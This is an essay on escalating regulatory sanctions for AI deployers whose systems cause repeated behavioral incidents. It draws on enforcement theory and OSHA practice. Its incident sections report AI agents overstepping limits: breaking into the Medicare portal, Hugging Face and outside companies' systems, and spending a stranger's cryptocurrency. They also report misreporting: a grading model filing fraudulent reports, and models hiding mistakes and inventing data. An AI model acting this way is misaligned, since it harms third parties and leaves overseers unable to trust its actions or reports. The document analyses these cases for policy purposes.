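# Escalating sanctions for AI deployers with repeated behavioral incidents

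## What are repeated behavioral incidents, and who is an AI deployer?

A behavioral incident is an event in which an AI system's behavior causes harm, breaks a rule or comes close to doing either. Examples include a chatbot insulting customers and a software agent breaking into a website while looking up a statistic. A power cut at the data center does not count, because the system's behavior did not cause it.

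Escalating sanctions are penalties and restrictions that become more severe when a company's violations recur or stay uncorrected. Regulators of factories, polluters and broadcasters have used them for decades. Applying them to AI is awkward, mostly because people disagree about when an AI system has repeated the same behavior.

### Deployers and providers

The usual terms, "provider" and "deployer", come from Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. A provider is an organization that develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, gives the examples of a hospital with a diagnostic tool and a bank that scores credit applications. Someone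 who asks a chatbot for recipes at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

Deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must themselves arrange human oversight, monitor performance, and stop using a system that poses a risk. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer that keeps logs only for that minimum may have deleted the records of a first incident before a second one happens, which would make the two hard to compare.

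In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the Act's deployer the "user" and keep "deployer" for firms in the middle of the supply chain that adapt a model for a particular job. They reason, fairly, that those firms shape the risk too. But for sanctions the Act's usage seems more convenient, because it refers to whoever decided to use the system and can take it out of service.

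One firm is often both provider and deployer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is both when it gives one of its own agents a research task. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The provider and deployer can also be different organizations. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a hacking exercise with models from two companies, the institute was using the systems and the companies had only supplied them. According to OpenAI, two of the 19 events in that exercise involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another lab's.

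### Incidents, near misses and violations

People who argue about AI misconduct tend to run four things together.

- An incident is the event itself, whatever the law has to say about it.
- A near miss is an incident that stopped short of harm.
- A violation is a breach of a legal duty.
- A proven violation is a breach that a regulator or court has established, or that the company has admitted.

Most sensible definitions of an incident include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, covers events that "did or could have caused harm". Both should count because a model's behavior can be equally bad whether or not safeguards prevent the harm. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, examined four cases in which Claude broke into outside companies' systems during tests with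 the usual safeguards off. It studied three of them in depth and found that the filters that ship with Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three. With those filters running, the same attempts by the same models would have been near misses.

An incident need not involve a violation. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was later asked whether OpenAI had escaped criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI agents also filled a dormant German-language wiki with their own posts. The EU's code for general-purpose models requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches and of serious harm. The Next Web's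 *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki episode fits none of the code's categories cleanly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

A deployer can also violate the Act without a behavioral incident. For example, a hospital violates it by deleting a high-risk AI system's logs after a month, even if every diagnosis was correct.

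Proving a violation takes time, so under a repeat-offender rule that counts only proven violations, the regulator may have none to count until well after the third or fourth incident. Counting incidents instead avoids that delay, but a company can then face harsher treatment for events that nobody has shown to be unlawful.

### How an AI fault recurs

Every copy of a given AI model is the same software, so a fault in one copy is present in all of them and appears wherever the right circumstances arise. A company can therefore learn about every copy from one incident, whereas an employer whose delivery driver runs a red light can retrain or dismiss that driver but learns only a little about the others. Because every copy shares the fault, the number of incidents grows with exposure, meaning the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred. A deployer with a hundred million conversations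 a day will see a rare fault many times a day.

This makes even counting incidents awkward. Anthropic counts four, but one of them consisted of four separate runs of the same test, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company each time. Counting runs instead would give seven.

The fault is also a tendency, so a copy can behave well by luck. In another of the four cases, an internal research model stopped its attack once it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic then re-ran the model from points along the same record, and in most of the re-runs it kept attacking. A month without another incident is therefore weaker evidence that the fault is fixed than it would be for a human employee who had been reprimanded.

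But one update can repair every copy at once, and companies can withdraw a system while they work on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

But updates often fix a problem only partly. Anthropic built a simulation of its worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In these tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models engaged in the same kinds of behavior about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement but not a full fix, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulation results carry over to the real world. It also looked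 for a single root cause in its training and did not find one, which makes it hard to promise that the fault is gone.

A fix does not always end the harm. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users, yet the opinion post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames the model for serious harm to users even after the withdrawal. Waymo's driverless cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix. An update can also bring back an old fault or create a new one, because a change meant for one behavior can affect others that nobody was checking.

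### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI afterwards set up a public page for cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the page held 19 cases by 16 October. The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and the company did not find or disclose them until months later.

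The incidents vary. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Another paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency. In the October case, a model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes and made up data. OpenAI released those six reports on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for future disclosures.

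The Medicare breach has the best-documented dates, because the Australian government tabled nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates. The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, got into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, but used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the message until the next day. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records. Albanese called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". In November the government announced plans for a dedicated AI regulator that could impose significant penalties, including on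 companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

Anthropic's series is shorter, with four break-ins. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered three that the company had found by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. That search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth break-in, from January, which it disclosed in September. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as severe. All four break-ins happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

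In several of these cases, enough time passed between the event and its discovery to matter for any rule about repeat incidents. The dates below come from Information Age, Forlini and Anthropic.

| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Company disclosed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | September |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September (to the agency) |
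| OpenAI agent's use of a stranger's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | October |
| OpenAI grading model's fraudulent reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October |

### Grok's three episodes

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on Musk's social network X. Its behavioral incidents happened in front of users, so they were easy to discover.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its standing instructions and promised closer checks. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and removed an update that it said was faulty and had caused the posts.

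Then, in the winter of 2025–26, users used Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. X responded by pointing to a warning that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which puts the blame on the user. In October 2026, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation. That month's update also covered X's first quarterly report on how it handles complaints about suspected hate and terrorist content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says the regulator still had serious concerns in that area.

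### Did any of these companies repeat itself?

The dates of the incidents on OpenAI's list count against treating them as one offense and 18 repeats. Most happened in May or June, before the Hugging Face break-in and before OpenAI had found many of them, so the company had not yet made any corrections that could fail. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had some notice. How much a company must know before its next incident counts as a repeat is a policy question that the dates alone will not settle.

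Another objection is that many of the incidents happened in testing. Anthropic's four did, and the company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything and more safeguards are running. The agent in the Medicare case was also internal and lacked the protections of a public product. The objection is reasonable about what the incidents predict for customers, but it is a poor reason to discount the harm, since the outside companies whose systems Claude entered had not agreed to be part of a test.

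The hardest disagreement is over which incidents count as the same kind. Grok's three episodes involved a political obsession, praise for Hitler and sexualized images. They are three first offenses if incidents are sorted by content, but a year of repeated failures by xAI to control its chatbot if they are sorted by company. Sorting by cause gives yet another answer. Anthropic traces its break-ins to recklessness and a habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence, and it says it had seen milder forms of both before, including in a business simulation where Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing. Price-fixing and breaking into a company's servers look unrelated, but by Anthropic's analysis they may be the same fault. Similarly, in OpenAI's October case, a grading model tried to file fraudulent reports, which is new compared with break-ins but a repeat compared with the invented data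 OpenAI had reported three weeks earlier.

Companies have a stake in this sorting. Outside researchers documented over 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, going back to mid-May. OpenAI had known about the episode but had not made it public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's reason, which was that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared". A company deciding what is newsworthy can treat that similarity as a reason to stay quiet, but it is also why a regulator looking for repeats would want to hear about the wiki.

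A regulator that wants to escalate sanctions has to define a repeat incident. That means deciding which earlier events to compare a new one with, how similar they must be, and whether the company must have had a chance to correct the first. The regulator also has to decide which events require a review by someone outside the company. Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate its break-ins, but without such a requirement, a company can choose its own reviewer or have no outside review at all.

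## Why treat a second violation more harshly than the first?

Most legal systems punish repeat offenders more harshly than first offenders. Economists have had a hard time justifying this, as Miceli concedes in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* (2012), even though it seems obviously right to most people. The most influential argument for escalation came from researchers who had studied inspectors at work and wanted to know when an inspector should punish a company and when to reason with it.

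### The enforcement pyramid

The standard answer comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They argue that a regulator should have a set of responses ranked by severity, called the enforcement pyramid, and should normally start with the mildest.

*Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (Braithwaite, 1989) gives an example of an enforcement pyramid. The regulator first tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. If the firm still refuses, the regulator shuts the plant or suspends its license, and as a last resort it revokes the license. Regulators use each step less often than the one below it, which gives the pyramid its shape. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator steps back down. Another industry might need different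 steps.

The case for starting gently rests on why companies obey the law. Braithwaite assumes that most comply most of the time because it is the law, that some comply only when it is profitable, and that every company is a mixture of the two. Companies that comply only for profit will exploit a regulator that only persuades, but a regulator that mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of companies inclined to comply and waste money on litigation. Braithwaite remarks that a punitive mining inspectorate "will spend more time in court than in mines". Punishment also leads companies to look for loopholes, and governments respond with ever more specific rules. Braithwaite adds that regulators must rely on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and AI largely fits that description.

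A regulator's threats are more credible when it has many levels of sanction. Some regulators have only one effective power, taking away a license. Braithwaite's example is forcing a TV station off the air, which is so drastic that no regulator could get away with it except after an extraordinary offense, and the station knows this. A regulator that can issue a warning, a modest fine or a large fine always has a next step it could plausibly take.

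Braithwaite also thinks that the height of the pyramid matters. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, one group had enormous powers and almost never used them. The central bank could take over other banks, and the oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. Braithwaite called these agencies "Benign Big Guns" and suggested that they could regulate gently because everyone knew what they could do. However, the data could not show how well any of the agencies did their jobs, and a regulator that never uses its powers may be timid rather than feared.

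### Tit-for-tat

The pyramid elaborates on a strategy with only two settings. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) treats enforcement as a repeated game between a firm and a regulator. The firm can comply in good faith or evade, and the regulator can be flexible or enforce every rule to the letter. In the paper's pollution example, loosely based on two Californian cases, the firm cares about its annual costs and the regulator cares about tons of pollution prevented.

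| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; 100 tons prevented | Firm pays $4 million; 125 tons prevented |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; 50 tons prevented | Firm pays $3 million; 75 tons prevented |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does, and the regulator prevents 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. So they end up in the bottom right corner, where the firm pays $3 million and the regulator prevents 75 tons, although both would have preferred the top left.

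If they keep meeting, the regulator can play tit-for-tat. It starts out flexible and afterwards treats the firm according to what the firm did last time. A firm that evades saves $1 million in the first year and then pays $1 million extra in every later year in which it goes on evading. Whether that is a good deal depends on how much the firm cares about the future. Let *w* be the value that the firm places today on a dollar in the next round. Then, in millions of dollars:

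Cost of always complying = 2 / (1 − *w*)

Cost of always evading = 1 + 3*w* / (1 − *w*)

Complying is cheaper when *w* is above 0.5. Scholz put *w* at about 0.8 for a typical company of the time, whose capital cost it 20% a year. At that value, complying costs $10 million in total and evading costs $13 million.

Scholz also derived a general condition, which covers firms that alternate between complying and evading and firms that have already evaded once:

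*w* > the larger of (*t* − *r*)/(*r* − *s*) and (*p* − *s*)/(*t* − *p*)

Here *t* is the firm's payoff from evading a flexible regulator, *r* from complying with a flexible one, *p* from evading a strict one and *s* from complying with a strict one. The payoffs are negative because they are costs. In the pollution example both fractions come to 0.5.

Two features of this game matter for escalating sanctions. First, *w* includes the chance that there will be a next round. If the firm thinks there is only an even chance that the regulator will come back, *w* drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and evasion becomes the firm's better choice. Second, cooperation depends heavily on forgiveness. When Scholz added fines to a version of the model, whether firms cooperated depended on how much less a cooperative firm paid than an evasive one, and the overall level of the fines made no difference. This is slightly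 at odds with Braithwaite's view that taller pyramids work better, although a higher maximum leaves more room for a discount.

Tit-for-tat makes the most sense if many companies are waiting to see what happens to the others. Scholz cites Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles had the impression, not based on measurements, that 20% of firms would always comply, 5% would never comply, and the other 75% would comply if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing.

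### Harrington's two groups of firms

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used a similar idea to explain why firms mostly complied with American environmental law even though inspections were rare and fines were low. He argued that a regulator could divide firms into two groups by their records and watch the group with the worse record much more closely.

In one example, complying with a rule costs a firm 100 in each period. Inspectors visit a firm in good standing with probability 0.1. If they find a violation, they move the firm to a watched group without fining it. They visit watched firms with probability 0.5 and fine violators 150. A watched firm that passes an inspection returns to good standing. The firm's discount factor is 0.95, so it counts a cost of 100 in the next period as 95 today.

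The expected fine in the watched group is 0.5 × 150 = 75, which is less than the 100 that compliance costs. A firm that thought only about the current period would therefore never comply. But suppose that the firm violates while in good standing and complies while watched. Let *G* be its total discounted cost from now on if it is currently in good standing, and *W* the same if it is currently watched:

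*G* = 0.95 × (0.9*G* + 0.1*W*)

*W* = 100 + 0.95 × (0.5*G* + 0.5*W*)

The first equation includes no cost today, because the firm violates without paying anything, and a 0.1 chance of moving to the watched group. The second includes the 100 that the firm spends on compliance and an even chance of an inspection that returns it to good standing. Solving them gives *G* ≈ 306 and *W* ≈ 468, so good standing is worth about 161 to the firm.

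A watched firm that complies has a 50% chance of getting there in the next period, which is worth 161 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 77 today. Compliance also saves 75 in expected fines, for a total benefit of 152. This exceeds the cost of 100, so the firm complies.

In good standing the sums come out the other way. Complying still costs 100, but it only removes a 0.1 chance of being watched, which is worth about 15. So the firm violates. On average it violates for ten periods before an inspector catches it, and then complies for two periods before an inspector clears it. It complies a sixth of the time. The alternatives would cost it more:

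| Firm's strategy | Total cost from good standing | Total cost from watched group | Share of time in compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 | All |
| Comply only when watched | 306 | 468 | One sixth |
| Never comply | 983 | 1,500 | None |

Economists call this extra incentive "leverage", and it can be strong. The watched firm in the example would keep complying even if compliance cost 320, more than four times the expected fine. The scheme also needs only one inspection every six periods on average. If the regulator spread those inspections evenly over time and kept the fine at 150, the expected fine would be 25 and the firm would never comply.

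But because the first offense is free, the firm is in violation five sixths of the time. Making the watched group harsher does not solve this. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, explains that a firm will comply all the time only if the expected fine in good standing exceeds the cost of compliance. In the example, that would take a fine of at least 1,000 for a first offense, and a regulator that could charge that much would hardly need a watched group. A firm that always complies spends 100 a period in either group, so it loses nothing by being moved. The threat of being moved works only because firms in good standing are free to violate. That may be tolerable for late paperwork, but it is a bad scheme for violations that could kill people.

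Friesen also found that the regulator can get this leverage without using the firm's record. It can move firms into the watched group at random, never inspect the others, and release a watched firm only when it passes an inspection. If the regulator in the example replaced the 0.1 chance of inspection with a 0.1 chance of a random move, the firm would behave as before and the regulator would need half as many inspections. This method stops working if compliance is very expensive or the regulator wants a very high compliance rate, and companies would presumably resent being watched for no reason. Still, it suggests that the rules for leaving the watched group matter more than the rules for entering it.

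Real people respond to these incentives less sharply than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had 114 students play the part of firms. In one treatment, compliance cost 200 and the expected fine in the watched group was 150, so leverage was the only selfish reason to comply. The model predicted that students would never comply in good standing and would always comply when watched. They complied 11% of the time in good standing and 63% of the time when watched. Leverage therefore raised compliance, but by less than predicted, at least among undergraduates playing for about $13. Economists have since tested the idea on real plants under the US Clean Air Act.

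Two papers also raise doubts about the theory. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington assumed identical firms whose compliance costs the regulator knows, and shows that the results may not hold without those assumptions. *Regulatory dealing: revisiting the Harrington paradox* offers a different explanation of the original puzzle: the regulator overlooks violations in some areas in return for better compliance in others. If that is right, high compliance with low fines is not much evidence for the watched-group explanation.

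### When is a flat penalty better?

In the standard economic theory of enforcement, the offender's record does not matter. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) gives the basic rule that the best fine equals the harm divided by the probability of catching the offender. If a violation does $1,000 of harm and regulators catch one in four, the fine should be $4,000. The expected fine is then $1,000, so only firms that gain more than that will violate. Because their gain exceeds the harm, their violations are worthwhile on this view, and a second one is no worse than the first. Miceli compares a repeat violation to buying the same product twice.

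A flat penalty is therefore best when the fine is already at the right level, the chance of detection stays the same, and society is content for firms to break the rule if they gain enough from doing so. The last condition seems fine for overstaying at a parking meter but strange for most safety rules.

The first condition often fails as well. Inspections cost money, so Polinsky and Shavell argue that regulators should tolerate some underdeterrence, and the law usually caps fines. *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) uses a two-period model to show that, in that case, treating people with records more harshly can deter the first offense, because a potential offender risks both today's fine and a higher fine for any later offense. Miceli notes, however, that in this model someone who offends twice pays the maximum fine both times. The lower fine goes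 to people who offend for the first time in the second period, so it is more a discount for a good record than an escalating penalty.

Some economists go further and recommend declining penalties. Emons, in *Subgame Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, finds that if offenders have limited wealth, the best policy is to take all of it for the first offense and nothing for the second. Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues, in *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model*, find experimentally that declining fines reduce risky behavior more than rising ones. This seriously challenges the idea that escalation deters better. However, Emons's result assumes that offenders cannot afford to pay twice, which is not true of the largest AI companies.

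The better arguments for escalation rest on what a regulator can learn from repeated violations. A first violation may be an accident, but a company that violates repeatedly is more likely to be careless or to be profiting from its violations, which helps the regulator judge what it would take to deter that company. The regulator learns much less from a long record that merely reflects heavy use, or from incidents that all happened before the company knew of the fault.

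Offenders may also learn to avoid detection, a case that *Repeat Offenders* (Mungan, 2010) considers. Under the basic rule, if experience halves an offender's chance of being caught, the right fine doubles. But if regulators watch known offenders more closely, the chance of detection rises and the right fine falls. A regulator that escalates both inspections and fines should account for the fact that they are partly substitutes.

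Miceli's own explanation is that the regulator does not know what it will take to deter each offender, that punishment is costly to impose, and that some offenders will offend whatever happens. A heavy first penalty has to be imposed on all of the undeterrable offenders, while having no first penalty allows a round of offenses by those who could have been deterred. In a simple model where threats would work on four in five offenders, a free first offense is worthwhile only if punishing one offender costs society more than four times the harm of one offense. Fines cost little to impose, so a free first offense will rarely be worthwhile when the penalty is a fine. It might be worthwhile when the penalty is suspending a service that hospitals depend on, because that costs society much more. This suggests that regulators should be more willing to start high with fines than with suspensions.

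If the first offense already draws the maximum penalty, an offender has no reason to choose a minor violation over a serious one, so it makes sense to hold harsher penalties in reserve. Polinsky and Shavell's survey, which makes this point, also explains that mistakes weaken deterrence. Suppose regulators investigate half of all firms, guilty or innocent, and the fine is 1,000. If they wrongly clear 20% of the guilty firms they investigate and wrongly punish 10% of the innocent ones, a violator expects to pay 400 and an innocent firm 50. Violating then adds only 350 to a firm's expected fine, compared with 500 if regulators made no mistakes. Under an escalating scheme, a wrongful first finding would also raise the penalty for the next one, so first findings need to be accurate even when their own penalty is trivial.

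### Objections to the pyramid

The pyramid is more than thirty years old and has been very popular with regulators, but it has also drawn criticism. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects most of the objections.

One objection to starting with advice is that firms differ in motive and capacity. A regulator's signals may matter much less to a company than competition or the culture of its industry. If a particular problem comes mainly from firms that ignore advice, starting with advice wastes time. Braithwaite came to accept much of this. His 2002 revision still begins with negotiation, but the next step depends on the firm. Well-meaning firms get more negotiation, calculating firms get deterrence, and incompetent or irrational firms lose their licenses. This is more sensible, but as Baldwin and Black observe, it departs from the game theory behind tit-for-tat, which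 assumed rational players. It also requires the regulator to work out which type each firm is, and calculating firms have a strong incentive to look well-meaning.

The pyramid also works best with one regulator and one firm that meet often. In practice, several bodies may share enforcement. When Baldwin and Black studied British environmental enforcement in 2005, they found that the environment department, local councils and the police all dealt with illegal waste dumping. A firm that gets different messages from each may not notice that any of them is escalating. In other cases, the regulator and the firm may meet too rarely for escalation to begin, which is the problem of a low *w* in Scholz's game.

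Even a regulator that wants to escalate may lack suitable sanctions. British courts often imposed fines too low to worry a calculating offender, while revoking the license of a major utility was too drastic to be a credible threat. This is an argument for legislatures to create sanctions between those extremes. Where the state is weak, John Braithwaite proposes "networked escalation", in which the regulator brings in other organizations to add pressure.

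Fairness is a harder problem. Baldwin and Black cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who objects that the pyramid bases the response on the firm's cooperation rather than the harm it did. A cooperative firm could get a light penalty for widespread harm while an uncooperative one got a severe penalty for something trivial. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, defends concessions to people who admit fault and try to put things right, arguing that rigid rules can produce consistently unreasonable decisions. That is a fair criticism of rigid rules, but it does not really answer Yeung's objection. A better answer would be to set a minimum response based on the seriousness of the harm and consider cooperation only when deciding whether to go above it.

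Close cooperation also makes it easier for an industry to capture its regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups a formal role in enforcement and enough information to challenge both sides. Critics replied that such groups might become unaccountable "shadow regulators" or halt the process, and that nobody can be sure whom they represent.

Punishment can also have side effects. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves recognized that it is difficult to return to milder sanctions once a harsh penalty has damaged the relationship. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) argues that the strategy's success depends on how well the law matches people's moral views: whether they support what it requires, accept the authority of whoever made it, and agree with how it assigns blame. This is a hypothesis rather than a finding, but the last condition looks hard to meet for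 AI. A deployer that followed its provider's instructions may feel blameless when the model misbehaves a second time, and a harsher penalty might make it resentful instead of careful.

*Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) reports that regulators have found gradual escalation challenging in many respects. Mascini suspects that practitioners liked the pyramid partly because it gave theoretical support to the professional autonomy they already wanted. Valerie Braithwaite describes a troubled program at the Australian tax office, an early adopter of the pyramid. Tax officers visited used-car dealers, supposedly to check their registration details and build a good relationship, but were unsure whether they should also look for signs of tax evasion. The dealers did not believe the official reason, since the government already had their details, and some visits did lead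 to enforcement action.

John Braithwaite responds to the practical criticism that people have fixated on the diagram. He says the pyramid is only a presumption in favor of trying gentler methods first, and that listening to the people involved matters more. He has also added a second pyramid, of rewards and support for companies that do better than the rules require. Braithwaite cites studies as evidence that the approach is effective, but according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)*, a broadly sympathetic overview from 2020, it is unclear how successful the approach has been overall.

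### When to skip rungs

A regulator should not always start with the mildest sanction. Baldwin and Black give the clearest exception, a risk of catastrophe. If the next violation could be disastrous, waiting to see whether a warning letter works is reckless. They would also start higher when there is good evidence that a firm will not respond to persuasion, and sometimes when the risk is merely high. Braithwaite's revision implies another exception for firms that lack the ability to comply, since a fine will not give them that ability. The game theory suggests a further exception for companies that do not expect to meet the regulator again. They have little reason to care about harsher sanctions later, so the first response has to be strong enough on its own.

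The main argument against skipping rungs on a sanctions ladder is that companies may see it as unfair and cooperate less afterwards. But much of that resentment is presumably about being blamed, and a regulator can act quickly without assigning blame. It can order a company to suspend a dangerous system today and decide whether to impose a fine after it learns what happened. A ladder for AI deployers could keep those two decisions separate.

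## How does workplace safety law deal with repeat violators, and does it work?

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had a special rule for repeat violators since the 1970s. It has had to settle questions that an AI regulator would also face, such as how long a company's record should last and whether a violation at one site should count against another site.

### What makes a violation "repeated"

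The Occupational Safety and Health Act sets a higher maximum penalty for an employer that violates it "repeatedly", but does not define the word. OSHA (1999) wrote to a manufacturers' association that it calls a violation repeated if the same employer has committed a substantially similar one before. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the handbook for its inspectors, adds several conditions.

OSHA can treat a violation as a repeat only if its citation for the earlier one became a final order of the commission that hears employers' appeals before the new violation happened or an inspector saw it. An uncontested citation becomes final after 15 working days, but a contested one can take years, as in the case that led to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's decision in *Triumph Constr. Corp. v. Sec'y of Labor* (2018). A trench in lower Manhattan caved in and injured a worker in August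 2014, OSHA cited the contractor in February 2015, and the citation became final in October 2016. If another of Triumph's trenches had collapsed in between, OSHA could not have treated it as a repeat of the 2014 violation. AI incidents can happen much closer together than that, as OpenAI's did.

Whether two violations are similar depends more on the hazard than on which rule the employer broke. In the manual's example, an employer fails to require safety footwear and later fails to require hard hats. Both break the same rule on protective equipment, but the second is not a repeat because the hazards are different. Violations of different rules can also be similar. OSHA cited the manufacturer Caterpillar for a power press with no barrier to protect the operator's hands, and later for another press whose electronic safety barrier the company had allowed to be disabled. A federal appeals court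 agreed that these violations were substantially similar. The Caterpillar opinion, published by Justia, describes three tests that courts have used for similarity, two of which differ only in who has to prove it. AI faults will be harder to sort by hazard than faults in machine guards.

The Caterpillar court also worried that big companies would accumulate repeat citations simply because they have many sites. It wanted a test that identified a "failure to learn from experience". OSHA agreed, but added that large employers are usually better able to tell all their sites about a citation. OSHA's point seems right, and it applies even more to an AI deployer that can update every copy of a system at once.

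OSHA looks at an employer's record across the country. For the most dangerous violations, its offices check for earlier citations at all of the employer's sites in the same industry. This approach took decades to develop. According to the National Safety Council, OSHA originally counted only violations of the identical rule within one local office's territory, then widened the territory to the region and finally to the nation. Many states run their own safety agencies, however, and OSHA still cannot base a repeat violation on a state agency's citation. A citation from California's agency therefore doesn't count toward a repeat violation in Texas, which has no agency of its own.

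An earlier citation normally counts for five years from the date it became final or from the final date for fixing the hazard, whichever is later. The period used to be three years, but sources disagree about when it changed. The National Safety Council dates the change to early in the Obama administration, while the two sides in the Triumph case disagreed over whether it happened in 2010 or 2015. Triumph argued that its earlier citations, from 2009 and 2011, were too old to count. The appeals court ruled that it did not matter which period applied, because the Act contains no time limit and the manual does not bind OSHA or the commission. It also noted that this was Triumph's third violation in six years, and it upheld the $25,000 penalty. The ruling prevents companies from avoiding repeat penalties simply by waiting, but it also means that a company can never be sure an old citation no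 longer counts.

If an employer never fixed a violation, OSHA treats it as a failure to abate rather than a repeat and can charge up to $16,550 a day, normally for at most 30 days. The 30-day total of $496,500 is three times the maximum for a repeat, so an employer that ignores a hazard can pay more than one that fixes it and then lets it recur. OSHA can reduce the daily penalty for a partial fix, for example by 60% if the employer has corrected three out of five instances. This approach might be useful for AI updates that only partly work, which fall between a failure to abate and a repeat.

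### How much a repeat costs

The maximum penalty is $16,550 for a serious violation, meaning one that could cause death or serious physical harm, and $165,514 for a repeated one. OSHA last raised these amounts in January 2025, by about 2.6% for inflation. There was no increase in 2026 because the law ties the adjustment to the October consumer price index and provides no substitute, and a government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing that figure (OSHA, 2026).

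Most fines start from a lower base, which depends on how bad an injury could be and how likely it is. The penalty chapter of OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* then sets multipliers for repeats. For employers with up to 250 workers, OSHA doubles the base for the first repeat and multiplies it by five for the second, or by ten if it thinks that necessary. For larger employers the multipliers are five and ten. Small employers also get a discount for their size. For a violation in the most dangerous category, the fines work out as follows, before adjustments of up to 20% for the employer's record:

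| Employer | First violation | First repeat | Second repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 workers | $4,965 | $9,930 | $24,825 |
| 200 workers | $14,895 | $29,790 | $74,475 |
| 1,000 workers | $16,550 | $82,750 | $165,500 |

A large employer's fine therefore comes within $14 of the maximum on its second repeat violation. The fine for a third or fourth repeat is no higher, unless OSHA takes the unusual step of fining each instance separately.

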